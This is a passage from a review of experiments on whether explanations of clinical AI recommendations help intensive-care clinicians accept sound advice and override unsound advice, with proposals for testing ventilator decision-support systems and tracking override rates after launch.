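In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, for patients with sepsis. Both treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 patients by offline reinforcement learning, as VentAI did for ventilation. It sorts each patient into one of 750 groups and recommends the doses with the highest estimated value for that group.

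Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose hourly doses of both treatments. In the other 12 cases, the screen showed the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Every doctor saw all four versions, each with different patients. Different doctors saw the same patient in different versions, so the researchers could measure how far each addition shifted the doses from those chosen with the data alone.

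| Added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | No |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Yes |

The AI's advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every version, so they can't have spent much extra time on the explanation. The evidence that they followed the AI more readily than they followed their peers is weaker, because the two shifts in fluid differ by only 20 mL per hour, with standard deviations above 80.

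The explanation listed the five measurements that best matched the average for the patient's group. It showed why the AI had put the patient in that group but not why patients in the group should get that dose, so a doctor could agree with all five items and still have no reason to accept the advice. Some participants also said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that feature importance is a basic form of explanation, and suggest that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could.

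This design cannot show whether the shifts were improvements, because each patient in the records received only one course of treatment and the researchers had no correct dose to compare with. If doctors who see only the data give a patient 100 mL per hour, and doctors who also see the AI's advice give 190, the shift is 90 mL per hour whether the patient needed 50 or 250.

The same gap makes the explanation's lack of effect hard to interpret. In a made-up case, advice alone shifts every dose by 90 mL. Adding an explanation raises the shift to 130 mL when the advice is sound and cuts it to 50 mL when it is unsound. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 90 mL, so a very helpful explanation would appear to have no effect. The experiment shows that this explanation did not make doctors follow the advice more on average, but leaves open whether it helped them tell sound advice from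 unsound.

Doctors in the study rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither a doctor's rating nor their attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. A ventilator company that reports high satisfaction with its explanations has therefore shown little about how those explanations affect decisions.

### Most physicians stopped dangerous advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same research group, in which some of the advice was deliberately wrong. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician chose doses, saw the AI's advice on a large screen and then chose again. The researchers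 had written all the advice themselves, making it safe for four patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

Physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts physicians who did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have caught the error. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%.

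Some physicians who refused the advice were still influenced by it. Physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Some of that change came from the minority who accepted the unsafe dose, and the physicians most influenced tended to be those who asked for help. Even so, a log that recorded only "override" would not show whether the rejected dose had influenced the one the physician chose.

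In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also followed a script to try to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted advice they had been about to override. The numbers are too small to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, but the result shows that a colleague's confidence in a system can lead a physician to abandon a correct override.

These encouraging results probably overstate how well physicians would catch errors at the bedside. The errors were extreme, and the physicians had no time pressure and had to say each time whether they would stop the advice. They also knew that the system had never been tested prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which probably kept them alert. A nurse who has seen 200 sound proposals in a row may check the next one less carefully.

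Every physician saw explanations, so the 83% cannot show whether explanations helped. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, looked for indirect evidence with glasses that recorded where physicians were looking. The screen displayed four explanations alongside the advice:

- a sentence comparing the value of the recommended dose with the alternatives
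- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye holds still) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer increase might be expected if physicians used the explanations to detect unsafe advice. They also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often, as they might have done to work out what was wrong.

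The experiment leaves open whether explanations can be useful, for two reasons. The glasses gave usable data for only 19 physicians, which the researchers calculated was too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. More seriously, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who read them closely could not have used them to tell a dangerous dose from a reasonable one. The experiment therefore tested whether physicians turn to explanations when something looks wrong, but not whether a good explanation would have helped them identify the problem.

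Physicians' ratings again did not match their behaviour, measured here by how much they looked at each type of explanation. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall. The past cases scored lowest, at 1.4, yet physicians looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen, perhaps because the cases had the most text.

### Clinicians often accept part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that many clinicians neither accept nor refuse an AI recommendation, a response that counts of acceptance and refusal miss. The team rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. The clinicians treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP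 chart, and one with a chart of five alternative treatments. The last chart showed the estimated value of each option and how often other clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

Explanations improved the clinicians' opinion of the system but hardly changed their decisions. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, and said it increased their confidence more. About 42% of their decisions matched the AI's advice on both fluid and vasopressor, whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice.

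The recordings help explain why. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The other 12 negotiated, taking some parts of the advice and leaving others. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Others accepted the treatment but changed the dose. The system's doses sometimes looked absurd to them. One clinician compared 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

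The SHAP chart also misled some of the clinicians who took it seriously. Like the explanation in the dosing experiment, it showed why the AI had placed the patient in a particular group. One clinician read it as the reason for the treatment, could not see why a low blood urea level would favour fluid over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The rejection may have been right, but it was based on a misreading of the chart. Clinicians also rated cases as harder when they saw the alternatives than when they had no AI. This could be a benefit if they were thinking more carefully, or a drawback if they were trying to guess how the system works.

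The study is better evidence of how clinicians use advice than of how large each effect is. Each clinician made only one decision with each display, always in the same order, so practice may have influenced the ratings. The researchers tried to choose cases in which the AI disagreed with usual practice, but in two of the four its advice matched what most senior physicians in the study chose without it, so agreeing with the AI in those two was not evidence of its influence. Nobody knew the correct treatment for any of the four cases. Eleven clinicians said they would get more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the blood pressure responded, but the experiment did not allow this.

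### Biased advice in acute respiratory failure

The experiment with the strongest design is also the closest to ventilation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states who care for general hospital patients. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. These diagnoses have an accepted answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy.

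Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points of accuracy when they used the biased model, and explanations recovered about 2.3 of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so explanations may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

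The losses were larger than the gains. By a rough calculation, if a share p of cases gets biased predictions, AI without explanations stops helping when 2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p, or when p is about 20%. With explanations, the figure is about 33%. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance, and real biases may do more or less harm than those tested, but the calculation shows why a small average benefit offers little protection if a model fails badly for one group of patients.

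The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Unlike those in the simulated ward, they contained a clue that something was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians evidently did not use the clue, possibly because a coloured patch over a bone shows where the model found something, but not what it found or why that should matter. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on signs of the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

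### Trust, accuracy and what later studies have added

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which also found that explanations had mixed effects on clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust when they were clear, short and clinically relevant, but had no effect or lowered it when they were confusing, demanding or badly suited to the task. Researchers can't judge whether either result is a success unless they also measure whether the advice was right.

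Higher overall accuracy can also hide a drop in how often doctors catch a system's errors. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate but also less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. Both can happen if most of the advice is sound. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, doctors accept 80 of the sound outputs and correct 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so they are right 86 times. With explanations, they accept 88 and correct 3, so they are right 91 times but catch half as many errors. If explanations had this effect on an extubation predictor, overall accuracy would improve, but the patients it misjudged would be in more danger.

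Experiments that use only correct advice cannot test overriding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better accuracy with explanations, but all of its diagnostic advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians agree more often would have looked helpful. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar 2023 result, in which explanations of correct advice helped doctors who were not radiologists read chest X-rays.

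Experiments with wrong advice have been less favourable. According to Nagendran and colleagues, a study published in 2021 found that explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice on antidepressants. In another study from the same year, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem, far below the 83% of intensivists who stopped unsafe doses in the simulated ward. This difference does not show that explanations helped the intensivists, because they were working within their specialty, unlike the general practitioners, and the unsafe doses were extreme.

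Later work has not overturned these results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance. Many other recent studies collect clinicians' opinions. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists about three types of explanation, Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists, and Rahman and colleagues interviewed intensive-care staff about alerts that were all correct. None of these three studies measured whether anyone overrode bad advice.

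Research on ventilation also hasn't tested whether explanations help clinicians override bad advice. Gupta and colleagues reviewed AI support for acute respiratory failure but excluded studies in simulated settings, where researchers can safely give clinicians bad advice. Patel and colleagues ran a trial that recorded how much of a ventilator recommender's advice clinicians applied, but no group received the advice without the system's explanatory display. Claims that explanations help clinicians override bad ventilator advice are therefore inferred from studies of other decisions.

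### Do explanations of single outputs give false reassurance?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explainability methods are a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. In their view, an explanation of a single output reassures the clinician without showing that the output is right, and hospitals should focus on thorough validation instead.

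A hypothetical extubation predictor shows how the reassurance could be false. Suppose it is right in 80 cases out of 100. Its explanations list sensible inputs, such as a low oxygen fraction and a passed breathing trial, and they look plausible for 95% of its correct predictions and 90% of its wrong ones. Plausible explanations would then accompany 76 correct predictions and 18 wrong ones. When a physician sees a plausible explanation, the chance that the prediction is right rises only from 80% to 81%, but her confidence may rise much more. A test on patients from her own hospital could show her how often a prediction of "ready" is right there. Only 23% of the failure predictions from Chen and colleagues' predictor were correct, and knowing this helps a physician decide how to treat a low score more than a chart of the predictor's inputs does.

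Some experimental evidence supports this argument. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues' results also fit the argument, since clinicians lost accuracy even though the highlighted images contained evidence of bias.

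Clinicians tend to rank validation above explanation. Participants in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said they would need rigorous evidence of the system's effect on patients before they could trust it. In the dosing experiment, doctors rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.3 out of 5, although the questionnaire did not ask them to choose between trials and explanations.

The main reply is that these experiments tested weak explanations. In both studies of the AI Clinician, feature importance did not explain the choice of dose. The failure of that display is little evidence about whether clinicians would benefit from a forecast of what a proposed setting will do, a comparison with the alternatives or a warning that a blood gas is five hours old. The 2026 imaging review offers some evidence that the type of explanation matters. In an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual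 images produced better understanding and more trust than two methods that score parts of an image. But the participants were not experts, and better understanding and more trust do not necessarily mean that people will override errors.

Researchers are also trying explanations that users can check, and *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that these encouraged people to check the evidence in chest X-rays. Checking is a step towards catching errors, though someone can look at the right part of an image and still misread it. Researchers can also plant faulty explanations to test whether doctors respond to the content. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers made faulty explanations for insulin doses by shuffling the inputs and their scores.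 They had experts remove any combination that could be genuine, and did not warn the doctors. If doctors respond in the same way to real and shuffled explanations, they are probably not using the content.

Another reply is that validation also has limits. It measures how often a system is right across a group of patients, but a recommender with excellent trial results will still give bad advice if it receives bad data, for example from an oxygen sensor that has slipped. Only information about the individual output can reveal that. This reply is convincing for input warnings, but it is weak support for feature importance, which can present a false reading as a good reason for the advice.

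On present evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a hospital should not count feature importance as a safeguard against wrong advice, or accept it in place of validation. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about every kind of explanation, because researchers have barely tested the kinds that would be most useful for ventilation. Developers can still use explanations to find faults in a model, as Jia and colleagues did with the York model, because they have time to examine many outputs and test their suspicions.

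### What carries over to ventilation

Some of these findings depend on how intensive-care clinicians handle advice in general, and others on details of the task.

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice changes decisions even when nobody knows the best answer | Probably | Ventilator settings also involve judgement, and some ventilator recommenders use similar methods |
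| Clinicians accept parts of a recommendation | Probably, with more risk | Ventilator settings depend heavily on one another |
| Feature importance adds little influence | Probably for similar charts | The result says nothing about forecasts or input warnings |
| Physicians stop most dangerous advice | Uncertain | Nurses and respiratory therapists make many ventilator changes, and errors may be less extreme |
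| Explanations do little against a biased model | Plausible for extubation predictors, uncertain for settings | Jabbour and colleagues tested diagnosis and highlighted images |

Partial acceptance deserves the most attention because ventilator settings can need to change together. In sepsis, a patient who gets only fluid or only vasopressors may still get part of the intended benefit, since both raise blood pressure. In the earlier example of smaller, faster breaths, accepting only the smaller breaths would raise carbon dioxide to about 61 mmHg instead of 46. Accepting only the faster rate would lower it to about 30 and leave the driving pressure above the limit the change was meant to meet. If clinicians negotiate over ventilator settings as they did over sepsis treatment, the display needs to recalculate its forecast whenever someone accepts only part of a proposal.

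Clinicians also get quick feedback on ventilator changes. Driving pressure responds within a few breaths and oxygen saturation within minutes, so a clinician can compare a forecast with what happens and learn when to believe it. Participants in the sepsis and diagnosis studies made one decision per patient and never saw the result. Repeated feedback might therefore make forecasts more useful at the bedside than any of the explanations tested so far. Clinicians could also come to rely too much on forecasts that are right for weeks and then fail for an unusual patient. Feedback on extubation is slower, because a failure may take a day or more to appear.

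The results are hardest to apply to closed-loop controllers. Festor and colleagues came nearest when they asked physicians about stopping an automatic dose, but the physicians had the advice in front of them and a researcher asking for their decision. This removed the most difficult part of the task, which is noticing a problem without being asked. A nurse looking after a patient on a controller has to notice, for example, that the oxygen has been rising for an hour because of a faulty sensor. We can't tell from a study of physicians judging proposed doses how often nurses would notice this, or whether an explanation would help them do so.

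## Testing the explanations of a ventilator system before and during use

Evidence from other intensive-care decisions only partly applies to ventilation, so developers of ventilator systems have to test their own explanations. They should expose patients to a new display only after earlier tests have found its obvious faults. Zhao recommends testing healthcare systems based on reinforcement learning first on replayed records and in simulation, then in silent running, and finally in limited use and a controlled trial. Explanations need two more tests at the start, one of whether they match the model and one of whether people understand them.

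Three reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about the later stages of testing. DECIDE-AI covers early use with real patients, SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers trial results.

| Stage | What it can rule out | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical checks | Explanations that do not match the model or that change for no reason | None of the three |
| 2. Comprehension tests | Displays that many users misread | None of the three |
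| 3. Simulation with wrong advice | A large rise in accepted errors | None of the three |
| 4. Silent running | Late explanations, missing inputs, constant warnings | None of the three |
| 5. Supervised use | Frequent problems in real work | DECIDE-AI |
| 6. Randomised trial | Chance, or differences between patients, as the likely cause of a result | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI |

### Technical checks

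Testers can check fidelity by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and recording how much the model's output changes. Suppose an extubation predictor gives a patient a 0.80 chance of success. Testers replace the three top-ranked inputs with typical values, one after another, and the output falls to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, an average fall of 0.28 from the original 0.80. If replacing three randomly chosen inputs in the same way gives an average fall of 0.11, the ranking has probably found inputs that matter to the model. Testers need to repeat this for hundreds of patients. They should also change linked measurements such as tidal volume, pressure and compliance together, so that the model never receives a physically impossible combination of values.

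Testers should score an explanation's fidelity and its clinical plausibility separately. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measures fidelity by changing inputs, and plausibility by checking whether a standard organ-failure score would count the top-ranked measurements as severe. An explanation that names the patient's worst blood gas could score well on plausibility even if the model ignored that blood gas.

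An explanation should also change little while the patient's condition is stable. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to a model that makes a new prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. For two patients already in circulatory failure, many of the methods gave very different scores at consecutive time steps. Some also gave weight to measurements taken after the prediction, which a bedside system would not have had. Two patients are too few to show how common these faults are, but developers can check for them in thousands of records.

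Yadav and Subbian favour methods that make the scores change smoothly over time. But smoothing could hide a real emergency, so testers should also add a sudden change to the test data, such as a blocked breathing tube, and check that the explanation responds at once. If the scores jump while the patient is stable, testers should check the model's output too, because a faithful explanation will also be erratic if the model is.

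Some explanation methods are too slow to use at the bedside. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares methods on intensive-care records. One method uses a network's attention layers, which weight different parts of the patient's history. It was about 15 times faster than a common alternative and about as faithful, but it works only for models with such layers.

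Testers can check forecasts of carbon dioxide against later blood gases from patients whose clinicians made the same ventilator change as in the forecast. They can check input warnings by inserting old or impossible values into the data and counting how many the system misses.

### Comprehension tests

Once the explanation passes, testers show it to the nurses, physicians and respiratory therapists who will use it and ask them questions with known answers. "Which input had the highest score?" tests whether people can read the chart. A more important question is "Would turning the oxygen down to 40% make this patient ready for extubation?", because it tests whether they would act on a misreading of the chart. Asking people whether they like the display does not show whether they understand it, since clinicians in an earlier survey preferred the format they understood least.

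Small samples can miss a serious problem. If 20 nurses all interpret the display correctly, the true share of nurses who would misread it could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Each profession needs its own sample, because good results from physicians are weak evidence that nurses will read the display correctly.

### Deciding which advice is sound

To test whether clinicians override the right recommendations, researchers need to know which ones those are. Experts often disagree about ventilator settings, so researchers should combine several ways of judging the recommendations.

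The simplest way to identify unsound advice is to check it against limits that no one disputes. Yu and colleagues required arterial oxygen of at least 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide of at most 60 mmHg and peak pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O. These limits identify dangerous advice, but advice can stay within all of them and still be poor. In very sick patients, every available setting may break a limit, so advice should count as unsound only if a clearly better option existed.

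An expert panel can judge less extreme advice. Each member should work alone, without seeing the explanation or what happened to the patient. Researchers might call a proposal sound if at least eight of ten experts would accept it, unsound if no more than two would, and contested otherwise. They would score decisions only on the sound and unsound proposals, but should still describe the contested ones separately, because these may be common on real wards. Panel members should come from several hospitals, because colleagues can share bad habits.

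Simulated patients can show what would have happened on settings that nobody chose. In tests by Yu and colleagues, an earlier recommender called DeepVent had an estimated return of 0.79 on past records, compared with 0.46 for clinicians. But in the simulated patients, it met all the limits only 35% of the time, compared with 44% for settings based on clinicians' recorded practice. A high score on past records is therefore poor evidence that a particular recommendation is sound. Simulators also have gaps. For example, one that covers only the lungs and circulation would miss the danger of high carbon dioxide to an injured brain.

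### Simulation with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can now give clinicians a mixture of sound and unsound advice without risk to patients. They should create the errors by corrupting the system's inputs, for example with an old blood gas result, the wrong patient height or a slipped oxygen sensor, and then let the system produce both the advice and the explanation. If they write the bad advice by hand and attach an ordinary explanation, as in the simulated sepsis ward, the explanation will contain no clue to the error. Some cases should involve information the system never receives, such as a patient's brain injury, to test whether clinicians notice what is missing.

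To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers should compare advice that includes it with the same advice without it. Suppose clinicians make the right decision in 65% of cases alone, 72% with advice, and 78% with advice and an explanation. Comparing explained advice with no advice would show a gain of 13 points, but the explanation accounts for only 6 of them. Each clinician should see a given case only once, and researchers should randomly assign which clinicians see it with the explanation.

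To test a closed-loop controller, researchers can have a faulty sensor cause it to raise the oxygen while the nurse is busy with other tasks, then record how long she takes to notice and whether she takes over. They should not prompt her for a decision. With either kind of system, some sessions should include a long period of correct behaviour before the first error, because people who expect errors look harder for them.

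### A worked example with 200 recommendations

In this constructed example, two similar groups of clinicians judge the 160 sound and 40 unsound recommendations from the panel, one group with explanations and the other without.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice accepted | 128 of 160 (80%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Unsound advice overridden | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
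| Sound advice refused | 32 | 16 |
| Unsound advice accepted | 24 | 28 |
| Correct decisions | 144 of 200 (72%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |

A developer could truthfully advertise the rise from 72% to 78%, even though clinicians also accepted four more unsound recommendations. This pattern is realistic, since *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier work in which people believed plausible text explanations without checking them closely.

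Whether the explanation does more good than harm depends on what each type of error costs. If accepting an unsound recommendation does harm h and refusing a sound one does harm r, then:

change in harm = 4h − 16r

The explanation does net harm when accepting an unsound proposal (h) is more than four times as harmful as refusing a sound one (r). Counting r as one unit, total harm falls from 80 to 72 units if h is twice r, but rises from 272 to 296 if h is ten times r. Refusing a sound proposal to reduce the oxygen does little harm, whereas accepting a premature extubation could do far more, so researchers should set h and r for each kind of decision before they see the results.

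The break-even point also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the example, explanations raise acceptance by 10 percentage points for sound and unsound advice alike. If only 2% of the advice on a real ward were unsound, explanations would lead clinicians to accept 98 more sound recommendations and 2 more unsound ones out of every 1,000 given. The explanations would then do net harm only if h were more than 49 times r. This calculation assumes clinicians would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, but they may well catch a smaller share.

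By a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, the 10-point rise in accepted sound advice has a margin of error of about 8 points, while the 10-point fall in overrides of unsound advice has a margin of about 21. The study would therefore detect the benefit but miss the harm, because it included four times as many sound recommendations as unsound ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overrides from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 decisions on unsound advice in each group, and probably more if each clinician makes several.

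### Separating reliance from agreement

A clinician who accepts advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. Researchers record the clinician's choice, show the advice, and then record the choice again.

In an extended version of the example, clinicians first choose correctly in 100 of the 160 cases with sound advice and in 30 of the 40 with unsound advice. In the other 10 cases with unsound advice, they make the same mistake as the system. For simplicity, clinicians never change a choice that matches the system's advice.

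| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final choices that match the advice | 152 of 200 (76%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Switch fraction: first disagreements in which the clinician adopts the advice | 42 of 90 (47%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |
| Relative AI reliance: wrong first choices that the clinician corrects after sound advice | 28 of 60 (47%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
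| Relative self-reliance: right first choices that the clinician keeps after unsound advice | 16 of 30 (53%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The agreement and switch fractions both rise, but neither shows whether clinicians were right to follow the advice. The last two measures, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also uses, show the benefit and the harm separately. They also show that 10 of the 24 unsound recommendations clinicians accepted without explanations matched mistakes they had already made.

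Asking clinicians for a first choice before they see the advice may itself change their behaviour, and at the bedside the advice is often on the screen from the start. Researchers could therefore ask for a first choice in only half of the cases and check whether the final decisions differ between the two halves.

Published experiments offer limited guidance on what to expect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so intensive-care staff might respond differently.

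### Silent running beside normal care

A system that passes in simulation can still fail on live hospital data, so it should next run on that data with its output hidden from clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a similar testing sequence for AI in heart drug therapy and recommends using this phase to check for delays, missing data, poor calibration and patients the model cannot handle.

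To test the explanations, the team should also record how often each warning would have appeared, how old the main inputs were, and how many explanations arrived after staff had changed the settings. If half of all proposals would have carried a warning, the team can correct the threshold before staff learn to ignore the warnings.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies, most of which measured accuracy and paid less attention to how people would use the system. It found no formal guidelines for such trials, although the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes CANAIRI, an international project that is developing some. The results of a silent trial can go into a safety case, as they did for the British chest X-ray system in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities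 for optimised lung cancer detection*. Silent trials cannot show how an explanation affects clinicians' reliance on the system, because no clinician has seen the explanation.

### Supervised use

A small, trained group of clinicians should be the first to use the system with real patients, and a senior colleague should review each proposal they accept before anyone changes the ventilator. For a closed-loop controller, a trained person should stay at the bedside. Researchers cannot ethically plant errors at this stage, so they must rely on the system's own mistakes to learn whether clinicians override it when it is wrong.

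DECIDE-AI, the *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, covers this stage. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) drew on 151 experts to produce its 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The items include how much people used the system, when and why they departed from its advice, errors and harm, usability, and how performance changed with practice. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full checklist.

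A study can follow the DECIDE-AI guideline without testing the AI system's explanations. The experts who developed the guideline left out interpretability and trust because they knew of no accepted way to measure either, and they made a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline does not prove a study is well designed. A team evaluating a ventilator system should therefore add the reliance measures above and report them separately for each profession.

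Studies of AI in respiratory failure have rarely disclosed this much. The six that Gupta and colleagues reviewed included a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI items, and most did not report whether clinicians acted on the advice. Some were published before the guideline existed, so the low scores reflect how little readers can learn from the studies more than any failure to follow the guideline.

Developers may improve the display during supervised use if they report each change. They should freeze it before the trial so that it is clear which version produced the result.

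### A randomised trial

A trial of the explanation should give both groups the same advice and only one group the explanation. Input warnings should stay on for everyone, because it would be hard to justify hiding a known fault from a nurse. A third group without the system could show whether the advice itself helps. Clinicians may apply what they learn from an explanation to patients in the other groups, so researchers should randomise whole units or periods of time instead of individual patients.

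Ventilator-free days would be a poor main outcome. In the ACTiVE trial, an entire control system made no clear difference to ventilator-free days, so the effect of one part of a display would probably be too small to detect. The share of unsound proposals that staff carry out would be more informative, if panel members judge the proposals without knowing which group they came from.

CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to cover the skills users need, how people interact with the system and how researchers analysed errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. Reports often omit the error analysis, which *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* identifies as one of three main gaps across 35 trials.

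Few developers reach the trial stage. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A developer that stops after supervised use can claim that staff understand an explanation and that simulation showed no large rise in accepted errors, but not that the explanation improves care.

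### What a low override rate can mean

After launch, the hospital should track how often staff override the advice. A low rate might mean that the advice is good, that staff accept it without checking, or that junior staff feel unable to refuse it. It might also mean that the system mostly proposes no change, or has learned to propose what each clinician already prefers.

Two hypothetical units each receive 1,000 proposals and override 50.

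| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals | 40 | 150 |
| Unsound proposals overridden | 30 | 10 |
| Sound proposals overridden | 20 | 40 |
| Unsound proposals accepted | 10 | 140 |

Units A and B both have an override rate of 5%, but staff in Unit B accept 14 times as many unsound proposals. To tell the units apart, experts would have to review some of the accepted proposals. In a random sample of 100 from each unit, they would expect to find about 1 unsound proposal in Unit A and 15 in Unit B.

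Other records help to explain the rate, though each has limits.

- **Role and shift.** If nurses override 12% of proposals by day and 4% at night, the cause could be fatigue, fewer senior staff or easier proposals. The hospital should compare similar proposals before drawing a conclusion.
- **Reasons for overriding.** A short list could include wrong or old data, a fact the system lacks, a different treatment goal and bad timing. If staff must give a reason only when they refuse, accepting becomes the easier choice, so the system should sometimes ask for a reason after acceptance too.
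- **Time to decision.** The earlier warning about a five-hour-old blood gas takes about 16 seconds to read. If nurses usually accept such proposals within 4 seconds, they are probably not reading it.
- **Explanations opened.** Staff may open an explanation more often for difficult patients, so a high override rate afterwards does not show that the explanation caused the overrides. With ethical approval, the hospital could hide an optional explanation for a random share of proposals and compare the decisions.

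### When to change or remove an explanation

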